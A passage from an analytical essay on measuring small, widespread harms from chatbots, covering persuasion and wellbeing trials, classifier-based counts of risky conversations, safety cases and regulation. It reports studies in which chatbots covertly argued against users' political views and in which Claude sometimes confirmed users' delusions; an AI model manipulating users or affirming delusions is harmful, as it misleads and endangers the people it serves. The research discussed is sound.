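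Mistakes by the judge matter more as the margin shrinks. In ImpactBench, most experts agreed with the automated judge in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. If a judge wrongly flagged only one harmless conversation in 1,000, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms per million conversations, compared with 27 real failures. People could check the alarms, but they would also have to search for failures the judge missed.

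The definition of failure can make an even larger difference. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates incidents after release by multiplying a model's failure rate by the number of requests. It gave each model 90 prompts and collected 9,000 answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS produced gibberish 6.1% of the time. If a billion real requests resembled those prompts, counting gibberish as a failure would add 61 million incidents to the estimate. These answers might annoy users, but few would seriously injure anyone.

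Archiwaranguprok and colleagues accept that researchers must ultimately connect a model's behaviour to validated outcomes in people. That connection is hard to measure because it would be unethical to give users dangerous answers on purpose and count the injuries. Researchers could instead search a developer's records for users who received such answers by accident, follow up what happened to them, and compare their outcomes with those of similar users who received better answers. If the researchers' estimate of how often a harmful answer injures someone were ten times too low, a model could pass the behavioural test while causing ten times the permitted harm.

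## What studies of chatbot users can and cannot rule out

Trials of chatbot users typically recruit hundreds or thousands of people, far too few to test a margin of 0.0001 SD. They can still rule out larger harms. At a 2.5% error rate, a trial rules out any harm beyond the harmful end of its 95% interval, even if the researchers never named a margin.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to persuade them.

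Eight weeks of covert argument moved people's attitudes by 0.034 SD, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 SD, or 21 points. The abstract reports no confidence intervals for these estimates, so readers can't tell from it how much larger than 1 point the covert effect might be.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger chatbots pose to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. People in these experiments discuss an issue because researchers have asked them to. The experiments do find strong effects. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) studied 18,978 conversations and found that AI systems were more persuasive than world championship debaters. The systems were also nearly three times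 as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity.

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if these systems worked as well in practice as in experiments, somebody should have noticed the results, since every political campaign and intelligence agency can now use them. Tadepalli finds no evidence of such results. This is a good argument against a widespread shift of 20 points, which pollsters could hardly miss, but a weak one against a shift of 1 point, because a poll of 1,000 people is accurate only to within about 3 points and many other things change opinion at the same time.

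A shift of 1 point could still matter. Among 100 million users, about a million people would give a different answer. Campaigns also pay a lot for advertising that has effects of about this size. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, cite one study in which adverts moved vote choice by 0.7 points, too little to distinguish from zero, and another that estimated effects of 0.8, 1.2 and 2.3 points for different sets of American races. The comparison is rough because those studies measured votes, not views on a policy.

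The effect on a whole country would depend on whom the chatbot argued with. In the trial, it argued against each person's existing view. If it did that with 100 million users who were evenly split on the policy, it would change about half a million minds in each direction and leave overall support unchanged. Someone who wanted to win a vote would have it argue only with the half who disagreed, and support would rise by half a percentage point. That could decide a close vote, and the same chatbot could also argue about other policies. Some of the effect would fade, but *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of a conversation remained a month later. A chatbot in daily use could also keep renewing the effect.

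"Little effect" fairly describes 1 point compared with 21, and the result should reassure anyone who expected covert persuasion to work as well as open persuasion. But without a margin and an interval, the result doesn't show that the effect is negligible.

### A persuasion trial with a margin

Aldahoul and colleagues preregistered a smallest effect of interest for their experiment. They asked 1,523 Americans about proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. Before answering on a given topic, most participants discussed the proposal for three minutes with a randomly assigned language model.

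Some of the models had instructions to argue for the liberal or the conservative side. Aldahoul and colleagues gave the others no such instructions, but chose them because their answers to political questions on that topic leaned one way. The researchers wanted to know whether these models would shift people's views in the same direction.

The experiment measured this influence with an odds ratio, which compares the odds that people take the conservative side after talking to a conservative-leaning model with the odds after talking to a liberal-leaning one. A ratio of 1 means no influence. For the unsteered models it was 0.98, with a 95% interval from 0.82 to 1.17. That interval lies within the margin, which was about 1.56 on this scale, so the unsteered models passed. The models with instructions moved people by 10.6 percentage points more than the unsteered ones did. This is good evidence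 of assay sensitivity, meaning that the experiment could detect persuasion when it happened.

Aldahoul and colleagues set a wide margin. They report an odds ratio of 1.48 as a shift of 3.5 percentage points and one of 3.36 as a shift of 10.6. By the same conversion, their margin is about 4 points, and the exclusion bound of 1.17 is about 1.4 points. A 4-point effect would be larger than any of the advertising effects they cite. It would also be larger than their own main result, the 3.5-point average over all the models, which they describe as at least as large as the effect of professional campaign advertising. They therefore warn the public about an effect that is too small to matter by their own margin, which makes little sense.

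The smallest effect the trial ruled out is therefore more informative than the fact that it passed the test. The trial ruled out an effect as large as the biggest advertising estimate, 2.3 percentage points, but not effects as small as the other three estimates. An effect of 1.4 percentage points would mean 1.4 million people among 100 million users.

Aldahoul and colleagues planned to recruit up to 2,000 people but stopped at about 1,500, because by then they were very unlikely to find a significant effect of the unsteered models. Stopping early is a sensible way to save money when looking for an effect, but researchers who want to rule one out have a reason to continue, because more participants make the interval narrower. In this study, reaching 2,000 would have narrowed it by about 13%.

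They were less careful with another comparison in the same trial. To check that a balanced conversation has no influence, they had one model present both sides of each issue. The odds ratio compared with no conversation was 1.03, with a 90% interval from 0.84 to 1.27. They concluded that a balanced conversation does not by itself influence people, because the interval includes 1. But the interval extends beyond 1.25, their margin for comparing a single group with the baseline, so the balanced model would have narrowly failed an equivalence test.

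### Loneliness, mood and distress

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

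Everyone in the trial used a chatbot. Average loneliness fell by about 0.02 points a week on a scale from 1 to 4, but Fang and colleagues warn that holidays or the change of season could explain the fall. If loneliness would have fallen by 0.18 points over the four weeks without the chatbot, the actual fall of about 0.08 would mean the chatbot had made people 0.10 points lonelier. The trial therefore provides no exclusion bound for using a chatbot compared with not using one.

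The study by Fang and colleagues can compare different kinds of conversation. People who discussed personal topics ended up 0.032 points lonelier than people who chose their own topics, a difference reported as statistically significant (p = 0.02). But the standard error, 0.014, looks too small. The analysis seems to treat five loneliness scores from each of the 981 people as if they came from 4,905 different people. With about 327 people per type of topic, the standard error should be about 0.03, which is also the figure from a separate analysis in the paper's appendix. With that standard error, the difference is not significant, and the 95% interval runs from 0.04 SD less lonely to 0.12 SD more.

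Fang and colleagues also found that people who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it at the end of the trial. Participants chose how much time to spend beyond the daily minimum, so lonelier people may simply have talked more. Dependence is also hard to assess because researchers first measured it at the end of week 1, as Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) explain in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, which analyses the same participants. Any dependence that people developed in that first week therefore counts as part of their starting point.

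*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a more precise result from a month-long trial in which researchers adjusted some chatbots to seek a relationship with the user and others to avoid one. The difference in users' emotional health was 0.00 SD (interval −0.05 to 0.05), and the difference in social health was 0.04 SD (−0.02 to 0.10). A trial that didn't adjust for people's earlier scores would need about 3,000 people in each group to get an equally narrow interval for emotional health.

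The researchers describe these results as "no discernible effects" based on p-values of 0.913 and 0.339, not a test against a margin. The wording is accurate if "discernible" is read literally, but the results do not rule out a loss in emotional health as large as 0.05 SD, which is 500 times the margin of 0.0001 SD. If 100 million people had a loss of that size, and 5% of them were already above a clinical cut-off, about 540,000 more would cross it.

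In the same trial, relationship-seeking chatbots made people feel about 2.5 percentage points more positive in the moment, but this benefit shrank with repeated use. Someone who tested only single conversations would have concluded that these chatbots were good for their users.

Both trials compared chatbots with other chatbots. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) instead randomly assigned people to talk to Replika, a companion chatbot, or to play word games without AI. The researchers predicted that Replika would be no more habit-forming than the games. To confirm a prediction like this, researchers need a margin, the smallest increase in habit formation that would count as a difference.

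In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), people who had been through a breakup either had one session with a chatbot designed to change how they thought about it or only filled in questionnaires. A week later, the chatbot group's distress had fallen by 5.36 points more than the other group's, with an interval from 3.03 to 7.69. The whole interval is on the side of benefit, so the trial ruled out any average harm among people like those who stayed in it.

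But about a third of the participants did not complete the follow-up, including 42 of the 121 in the chatbot group. If the people missing from the comparison group resembled those who stayed, these 42 would have to have become about 6.8 points more distressed, on average, to cancel the benefit. That seems unlikely, since the chatbot users who stayed improved by 9.2 points. A rare and serious harm would be much easier to miss. Even if the chatbot seriously harmed none of the 79 people who completed the follow-up, the risk could still be as high as 3.8% by the rule of three, or 3.8 million people out of 100 million.

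*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested Flourish, a wellbeing app that people used on about 3.5 days a week. Compared with the control group, users became slightly calmer and avoided a small decline in wellbeing. Negative feelings such as sadness, the outcome that matters most for harm, did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.933). Readers can't reliably calculate how large an effect on negative feelings the study rules out, because the printed numbers are inconsistent. The estimate of 0.0008 and standard error of 0.10 give a test statistic of 0.008, but the paper reports 0.08.

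The table applies the main results to 100 million users. For loneliness and emotional health, it assumes that scores follow a bell curve and that 5% of people already exceed the clinical cut-off.

| Comparison | Estimate (95% interval) | Largest harm still possible | Among 100 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert political argument or an ordinary chatbot | 1 point (no interval in the abstract) | Unknown | 1 million changed answers, if the estimate is right |
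| Unsteered models with opposite political leanings | Odds ratio 0.98 (0.82 to 1.17) | About 1.4 points | 1.4 million changed answers |
| Personal or freely chosen topics, effect on loneliness | 0.04 SD (−0.04 to 0.12) | 0.12 SD | 1.4 million more people above the cut-off |
| Relationship-seeking or relationship-avoiding chatbot, effect on emotional health | 0.00 SD (−0.05 to 0.05) | 0.05 SD | 540,000 more people above the cut-off |
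| One breakup session or questionnaires only | 5.36 points less distress (3.03 to 7.69) | No average harm | None from an average shift |

Except in the first row, the figures in the last column are upper limits. The true numbers could be zero, or the chatbots could be helping. The table also assumes that all 100 million users would respond like the volunteers in the trials, which is doubtful for people in a crisis, who may be less likely to join or finish a trial.

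### Counting signs of trouble in real conversations

Developers can examine far more conversations than any trial can collect. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week of December 2025. One AI model screened out conversations where the risks being studied hardly arise, such as purely technical work, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on several scales.

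One of these scales was "reality distortion potential". A conversation counted as severe if, for example, Claude confirmed a user's delusion that the government was plotting against them. About 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) were rated severe. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe ones at this rate. Anthropic's summary of the study gives rates of about 1 in 2,100 for conversations that could severely distort users' value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for those that could severely distort their actions.

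In estimates published in October 2025, OpenAI found signs of suicidal planning among 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week, and signs of suicidal thinking in 0.05% of messages. With 1.2 billion weekly users, 0.15% is 1.8 million people.

These numbers are alarming, but they are not counts of people harmed by a chatbot. Many people who write to ChatGPT about suicide were suicidal before they opened it. The share of users with such signs is

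observed share = share without the chatbot + share caused − share prevented

and OpenAI measured only the left-hand side. If 0.10% of users would have been planning suicide anyway, the chatbot caused the remaining 0.05%, which is 600,000 people a week. If 0.20% would have been, it prevented 600,000. The same observation fits both cases, and also a chatbot with no effect. The figure is still useful for deciding how much effort to put into handling such conversations well.

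The figures for reality distortion are somewhat closer to a measure of harm, because they describe what Claude did as well as the user's state of mind. But most people who receive a bad answer may come to no serious harm. A rate of 0.076% is 760,000 conversations per billion. To stay within a margin of 2.7 serious events per billion conversations, at most about 1 in 280,000 of these could lead to such an event. If 1 in 1,000 did, the total would be about 280 times the margin. Sharma and colleagues didn't measure how often these conversations lead to serious events, and Anthropic says it can't confirm harm from snapshots of conversations.

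Sharma and colleagues looked for signs that users had acted on a distorted belief or adopted it more deeply, such as a user writing "you've opened my eyes". They found such signs of "actualized" reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations. In another 0.018%, they found signs that users had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. They think these figures are probably lower bounds, because people who regret following advice may never come back to say so. That would be right if the classifiers made few false alarms. The figures also lack a comparison with what would have happened without Claude, since a friend might have encouraged the same message.

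Among conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but this trend is equally hard to interpret. Claude might have become worse, but Anthropic notes that its users might also have changed, or become more comfortable discussing personal problems. User ratings do little to flag conversations with this potential, because users gave them a thumbs-up more often than average.

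### How false alarms distort rare rates

Even as counts of signs, these figures depend on a classifier that makes mistakes. Suppose a share π of conversations truly have the problem. The classifier catches a share s of those and wrongly flags a share f of the others. The share it flags is

p = π × s + (1 − π) × f

which researchers can rearrange to estimate the true rate:

π = (p − f) / (s − f)

When a problem is rare, almost every conversation is one the classifier could flag by mistake, so even a tiny false-alarm rate f can have a large effect on the observed rate. The table shows the true rates that would fit the observed 0.076% at different values of f, assuming the classifier catches 90% of real cases. The values of f are invented.

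| Harmless conversations wrongly flagged | True rate | Share of flagged conversations that are real |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,200 | 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,400 | 87% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 3,500 | 34% |
| 1 in 1,300 | Almost zero | Almost none |

The false-alarm rate can't be much higher than the rate in the last row, because the classifier would then have flagged more conversations than it did. So it classifies at least 99.9% of harmless conversations correctly, but this alone doesn't show whether most of the conversations it flags are harmful.

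Sharma and colleagues found that more than 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one severity level of human ratings. That test is too lenient for estimating how many conversations are severe, because it counts a "moderate" conversation rated "severe" as agreement. About 1 conversation in 245 was rated moderate for reality distortion potential. If about that many conversations were actually moderate and the classifier rated one in ten of them severe, those errors would make up more than half of the 0.076% rated severe. The screening step causes errors in the other direction, missing about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe ratings on any of the scales.

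The confidence intervals account for none of this. For actualized reality distortion, the interval runs from 0.045% to 0.052%, which reflects only the sampling error expected with 1.5 million conversations.

Sending more messages can also make a user more likely to be counted by mistake. Suppose OpenAI counted a person if a classifier flagged any of their messages, and the classifier wrongly flagged 1 message in 100,000. Among people who send 100 messages a week, about 0.1% would be wrongly counted each week, which is two-thirds of the reported 0.15%. A developer could then halve the reported number of suicidal users by improving its classifier, even if just as many users were suicidal as before.

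Researchers could estimate the share of false alarms by reading a random sample of the flagged conversations. The Claude study had only about 1,100 flagged conversations with severe potential for reality distortion. Privacy makes this harder, and Sharma and colleagues did not look at any user's data without permission.

### Comparing counts between versions

A count from one chatbot alone can't show whether added harm is within the margin, because the margin limits the difference between the chatbot and its comparator. The count may be high because the people in it were already in trouble, or low because it misses harms that leave no trace in the conversation.

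Developers can partly solve this problem by randomly assigning users to two versions of a chatbot and applying the same classifier to both groups. People who were already in trouble are then equally common in both groups, and false alarms mostly cancel out too, unless one version's replies cause more of them. If 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning each week, a developer needs about 1.4 million people in each group to rule out a 10% increase. A company with 1.2 billion users can do that, but a 10% increase across all of them would mean 180,000 more people showing these signs each week. Ruling out a 1% increase, or 18,000 people a week, takes 140 million people in each group.

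Such a test still measures only what users write, which may differ from how they are doing. If a colder version of the chatbot made suicidal users stop confiding in it, their messages would contain fewer warning signs, and the developer might conclude that the colder version was safer.

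## Using the margin in a safety case, and how a harmful system could still pass

Deciding whether a developer should release a chatbot requires comparing the evidence, such as a trial result or a count of warning signs, with a limit and defending the assumptions behind the comparison. Companies in safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power do this in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) equates "safe enough" with posing no unacceptable risk, which leaves open how much risk is unacceptable. For small harms spread over many users, a limit on total harm can specify that amount.

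### A short safety case

Suppose a company is about to launch a companion chatbot and expects 10 million regular users. A regulator will accept at most 10,000 more people (one user in 1,000) above the cut-off for probable depression after a year. If 5% of people already score above the cut-off, the margin is 0.001 / 0.103, or 0.0097 SD per user per year.

The company can't admit everyone at once, so it draws lots among 240,000 applicants. Half get access immediately and half wait a year. Everyone fills in a mood questionnaire at the start and at the end, and the two scores have a correlation of 0.7. The company could then write this safety case:

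| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | A year of regular use puts at most 10,000 more people above the cut-off than a year without access |
| Total limit | 10,000 people among 10 million regular users |
| Margin | 0.0097 SD per user per year, or about 0.000027 SD per conversation at one a day |
| Study result | Mood was 0.002 SD lower with access (95% interval from 0.0037 higher to 0.0077 lower), so the chatbot passes |
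| Assumptions | Mood shifts by a similar amount in everyone, applicants resemble later users, people who stopped answering fared no worse, and the harm does not grow after the first year |
| Monitoring | The company tracks use and reports of serious harm, and makes a random sample of new applicants wait so that it can repeat the comparison |

The first assumption is the weakest, because a few users might get much worse while the rest stay the same. The company could check it by counting the people above the cut-off in each group. But with 120,000 people per group, the interval for that count would extend about 1.7 per 1,000 either side of the estimate, which is too wide to test a limit of 1 per 1,000. A direct test would need about a million people in each group. Even with 120,000 per group, the count could reveal a severe harm to a small minority.

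The company should also write down the conditions under which its argument would no longer hold. A drop of 0.0077 SD would put about 0.8 more people per 1,000 above the cut-off, so the study supports the claim only up to about 12.6 million users. If harm rises in proportion to use, the study also stops supporting the claim once the average user talks to the chatbot about a quarter more than the trial participants did. OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that, for catastrophic risks, it documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold.

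Meeting the margin should not guarantee a release. The European Medicines Agency says in its draft guideline that passing a margin does not automatically lead to a favourable decision on a drug, because regulators also consider the quality of the trial and all the other results. If 12 people with access to the companion had attempted suicide, compared with three on the waiting list, the company would have to investigate before releasing the product, however good the average mood was.

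### When the two groups look too similar

A sloppy non-inferiority trial can help a harmful product pass. Suppose the companion lowers regular users' mood by 0.015 SD, which would put about 15,000 more people above the cut-off. Half of the applicants with access hardly open it, and a quarter of those on the waiting list use a rival's equally harmful chatbot. The expected difference between the groups shrinks to 0.015 × (0.5 − 0.25), or less than 0.004 SD, and the companion passes about half the time.

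Fleming (2007), in *Current issues in non-inferiority trials*, warns about such crossovers, especially soon after a trial begins. A company that analysed only the people who followed the rules could hide harm, because users who felt worse may have been the first to quit. Fleming recommends keeping everyone in the analysis and running the trial so that fewer people break the rules.

Researchers can also correct for low use by dividing the estimate and both ends of the interval by the gap in use between the groups, here 0.25. The estimate returns to 0.015 SD and the interval extends to about 0.038 SD, so the companion fails. This correction assumes that the lottery affected mood only through chatbot use, which would be wrong if people were unhappy about waiting.

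Missing answers can have the same effect as low use. Some statistical methods replace missing answers in both groups with scores from the same source. If a fifth of the companion's users stopped answering and the researchers gave them typical scores from the waiting list, the measured harm would shrink by about a fifth, or by more if the missing users were the worst affected. The European Medicines Agency says researchers should not normally use these methods for the main analysis. It says they should choose methods on the assumption that the new product is worse than its comparator, since that is when a false pass is most likely.

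The best way to demonstrate assay sensitivity is to include something with a known effect and see whether the trial detects it. Drug researchers can do this by giving one group the new drug, another an established drug and a third a placebo. The established drug should beat the placebo by about as much as it did in earlier trials. If it doesn't, the new drug's similarity to it is little evidence that the new drug works.

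Researchers could check that a chatbot trial can detect effects by including a treatment with a known benefit, since deliberately harming people would be wrong. But the known effect has to be about as small as the margin. In the political persuasion trial by Aldahoul and colleagues, models instructed to persuade had a 10.6-point effect, which does not show that the trial could have detected a 1-point effect.

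Suppose earlier trials found that an online therapy course improves mood by 0.3 SD. The researchers could add a third group of 120,000 people without access to the companion and give the course to one in 30 of them at random, which should raise the group's average mood by 0.01 SD. The analysts would not know who took the course. They should detect the rise about 93% of the time. If they missed it, a reassuring result for the companion would deserve little trust. This would test the questionnaire, the follow-up and the analysis, but the company would still need usage records to show that people had used the companion.

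When a trial has no third group, the European Medicines Agency expects researchers to compare it with earlier trials on the variability of the results, the amount of missing data and how often participants broke the trial's rules. Few earlier trials of chatbots are large or similar enough for this. The agency also notes that a trial showing an improvement doesn't need to establish assay sensitivity, because blurring the difference between groups rarely creates a benefit. A developer that could show its chatbot improves average mood would therefore avoid much of this problem.

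### Losing a little with every release

The companion's first trial compares using it with having no access to it, but later versions are more likely to be compared with the previous version. Suppose the company lets the share of safe answers fall by up to 2 percentage points with each release. With enough test questions, a release that loses 1.9 points will almost always pass. If 90% of the first version's answers are safe, six such releases in a row could all pass and lower that share to 78.6%, more than doubling the share of unsafe answers from 10% to 21.4%.

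Drug researchers call this "biocreep". Fleming describes how it could have happened with drugs for patients who have a fever and too few white blood cells to fight a fungal infection. The first drug won approval in the 1970s after trials with fewer than 100 patients, which did not reliably show that it worked. A second drug matched it. A third, voriconazole, succeeded in 23.7% of patients, compared with 30.1% for the second, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from 0.1 to 12 points worse. FDA advisers concluded in 2001 that this was not good enough. With a margin of 15 points, voriconazole would have passed and might have become the comparator for a fourth drug.

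The second drug succeeded in 49% of patients in its own trial but only 30.1% in the next, partly because the researchers had changed the definition of a persistent fever. A developer that updates its classifier between releases could create the same confusion, so it has to keep the measure fixed as well as the comparator.

To keep the total loss within 2 points over six releases, the company could divide the margin equally among them, but each release could then lose only a third of a point, and each test would need 36 times as much data. Comparing every release with the original needs far less data, because the margin stays at 2 points. The company would have to keep the original version running and test old and new side by side, in case users or their questions have changed.

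If the product improves, the original becomes too easy to match. Suppose the original gives 90% safe answers and the second version gives 95%. A later version could fall to 88%, seven points below the second, and still be within 2 points of the original. The company should compare each release with the best version so far. The European Medicines Agency gives similar advice for safety comparisons, where the comparator should usually be the best available treatment.

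OpenAI already uses a fixed comparator for one catastrophic risk. To judge whether a model helps novices create known biological or chemical threats, it compares the model against unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. If it compared each model with the previous one, small gains could add up to a dangerous capability without any single release showing a large increase.

### Choosing the test after seeing the results

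The European Medicines Agency strongly discourages setting or changing a margin late, because it is hard to prove that the data did not influence the choice. Using e-values does not solve this problem.

A company can also change the question after seeing the results. Suppose it hopes to show that its chatbot improves mood, finds no significant improvement and announces instead that the chatbot is at least no worse. The agency rarely accepts this switch from drug companies. The switch raises the suspicion that the company is rescuing a failed trial. The comparator may also be wrong for the new question, and participants' failure to follow the trial's rules may matter more than for the old one.

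A harmful chatbot could also pass if the company tests many outcomes and reports selectively. If the chatbot's harm sits exactly at the margin on ten independent measures, it has a 22% chance of passing on at least one, and the company could report only that one. The company should name every measure in advance and require the chatbot to pass them all, as Spotify does with its guardrail metrics. Similarly, if a developer tests 20 candidate versions that are each exactly at the margin, there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass, so the developer should retest the version it selects on new data.

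Averages can hide a harmful configuration, as the pooled scores in Gringras's study did. Suppose 5% of the companion's users switch on a memory feature that lowers their mood by 0.05 SD, and nobody else is affected. The average drop is 0.0025 SD, and the companion passes about 70% of the time. If half of all users later switch the feature on, the average drop becomes 0.025 SD and about 26,000 more people cross the cut-off. A developer can't practically test every combination of features, but can test the common and the most worrying ones separately, and recalculate the average when the share of users on each combination changes.

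A company can address most of these problems by giving an outside body a dated plan before the trial starts. The plan should state the margin, comparator, outcomes, configurations and analysis, including how the company will handle missing answers and check assay sensitivity. The outside body should also receive the results of every registered trial, because the company could otherwise run several and publish only the best.

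### Who should set the total

A registered plan can't make up for a total limit that is too generous. The developer, a regulator and the people exposed to the harm are the obvious candidates to set that limit.

The developer knows its product best and can act quickly, while a legislature may take years. Companies already make such decisions about catastrophic risks. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can approve or reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. But the developer has a reason to choose a high limit, because it earns money from every additional user while the users bear most of the harm.

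Drug companies have the same conflict of interest. Fleming reports that many sponsors of antibiotic trials favoured a margin of 15 percentage points in the cure rate, which let them run trials with only 300 patients. In such a trial, a drug that cured 10 points fewer patients than the standard drug would still pass 18% of the time. When the FDA proposed stricter margins, some industry representatives told its advisers at a 2002 meeting that such margins always require very large trials.

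Fleming calls the industry's complaint about trial size a myth. A trial with a 10-point margin needs 672 patients if the two drugs are equally good, but only 374 if the new one's cure rate is 3 points higher. The complaint is stronger for chatbots, where a margin of 0.0001 SD requires billions of people, but that does not make a larger harm acceptable.

A conflict of interest can also affect the choice of evidence. The maker of pemetrexed, a lung cancer drug, compared it with an older drug, docetaxel, and found almost identical death rates, so the evidence that pemetrexed worked depended on how well docetaxel worked. Earlier trials had tested docetaxel in nearly 600 patients, but the designers of the new trial left out the data from five-sixths of them and kept the most favourable comparison. They may have had a scientific reason, since the new trial used only one of the earlier doses, but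 Fleming observes that they may also have known the full data would make their drug look much less impressive.

A regulator doesn't profit from the product, can consider every company at once, and answers to the public, at least indirectly. But it depends on developers for much of its information and may come under pressure from them. It can also calculate a limit carefully and still lose public support, as happened with the failed American policy on low radiation doses.

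The people exposed to a risk have the strongest claim to decide whether it is worth taking, particularly when they also receive the benefit. For example, researchers designed a trial of celecoxib, a painkiller for arthritis, to rule out a 33% increase in heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths compared with another painkiller, naproxen. Fleming says that somebody would have to justify accepting an increase of almost that size in return for the pain relief and the lower risk of ulcers. Patients with arthritis are well placed to make that judgement.

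Asking a billion chatbot users is harder, because the many who benefit could outvote the few who are vulnerable. Some of the people harmed may never use the product, such as the spouse of someone a chatbot encourages in a quarrel.

The most defensible arrangement is probably for a regulator to set the limit on total harm after consulting a panel of users, vulnerable people and non-users. The developer would supply the evidence, and independent assessors could then check the safety case. In September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements and supported California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors. These measures would help with checking the evidence, but auditors would still need a limit to check it against.

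Whoever sets the margin can apply a consistency test that Fleming proposes for drugs. If doctors would consider a gain smaller than the margin an important advance, they can't also accept a loss almost as large as the margin. By the same reasoning, a developer that advertises a 1-point improvement in safety should not use a 2-point margin for declines in safety.

### Dividing the total among companies

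Companies have to share one total limit. Suppose a regulator will accept 1,000 serious events a year from all chatbots, and three companies currently cause 2,000. The table compares three ways of dividing the limit.

| Company | Conversations a year | Events now | Equal shares | Shares by use | Half of current events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 billion | 1,000 | 333 | 600 | 500 |
| B | 300 billion | 200 | 333 | 300 | 100 |
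| C | 100 billion | 800 | 333 | 100 | 400 |

Equal shares are simple, but they allow C's chatbot to be six times as dangerous per conversation as A's. Halving every company's current harm would require the same proportional effort from each, but it would reward C for its poor record by allowing it 4 events per billion conversations, while B, already the safest, would get 0.33. Sharing by use gives every company the same margin of 1 event per billion.

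Under that rule B would be allowed 100 more events than it causes, and the regulator could let it sell the unused allowance to A. Governments use such trading to cut pollution where it is cheapest. The total would stay at 1,000, but the harm could be concentrated among one company's users, so each person would still need the protection of an individual limit. Many people would also object to a market in permission to injure. Sharing the total by use, without trading, seems the better starting point.

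The harder problem is that no company sees the total harm across apps. *Safety cases for frontier AI* excludes "downstream developers", meaning companies that build products on someone else's model, from the developers that should make a safety case. A model's developer may know how many requests an app sends but not how the app's users are doing. The app's maker may know its own users, but it doesn't know what they do on other apps.

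Adding up the companies' own estimates might not give the right total either. Suppose the first 8 conversations a week do no harm and each one after that adds 5 in 10,000 to the yearly risk of depression. Someone who has 4 conversations a week on each of three apps has an added risk of 20 in 10,000. Taking away any one app would remove all of this risk, so if each company ran a trial that took away its app, each would estimate that its app added 20 in 10,000, and the three estimates would add up to 60. If each company instead studied people who used only its app, for 4 conversations a week, all three would find no harm.

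To measure the sum, researchers have to follow people across all the chatbots they use. A regulator could commission such a study and charge each company in proportion to how much its chatbots are used. This would also help small companies, which could not test the margin alone. Even if an event never happens without a chatbot, showing that its rate is below a margin of 1 in a billion takes about 3.7 billion conversations with no case. A company with a billion conversations a year would need almost four years to collect that many.

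### What current rules require

None of the main laws and codes for the most advanced AI models sets a total of this kind. The European Union's code of practice comes closest to requiring one. According to the summary in *AI Act Documents*, companies that sign it must specify criteria for which systemic risks they will accept and use those criteria to decide whether to proceed. But the companies choose the criteria themselves. The code's safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, not to AI systems, so a company is not covered merely because it builds a companion app on such a model.

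The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk partly by a model's reach and its effects on public health. A small harm to hundreds of millions of people could arguably qualify, but a company that reads the definition this way would still have to choose its own margin.

*California SB 53* (2025) is narrower. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, from a "single incident". The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with making a chemical weapon. A chatbot that caused 1,000 emergency admissions a year would fall outside this definition, because each admission would be a separate incident with one victim.

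New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 covered harm to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or from AI conduct that would be a crime if a person did it. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's. Both states' laws mainly require disclosure. They define the disasters that developers must plan for, but set no probability of disaster at which a developer must stop.

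OpenAI's own rules similarly count a risk as systemic if, among other possibilities, a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Of the company's four risk categories, harmful manipulation is the closest to a diffuse harm, since it includes influencing public opinion. OpenAI calls its approach to this category exploratory, has set no risk tiers for it and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Monitoring could expose an organised influence campaign, but it is unlikely to reveal that a chatbot has moved its users' opinions by 1 point unless the company also has a comparison group.

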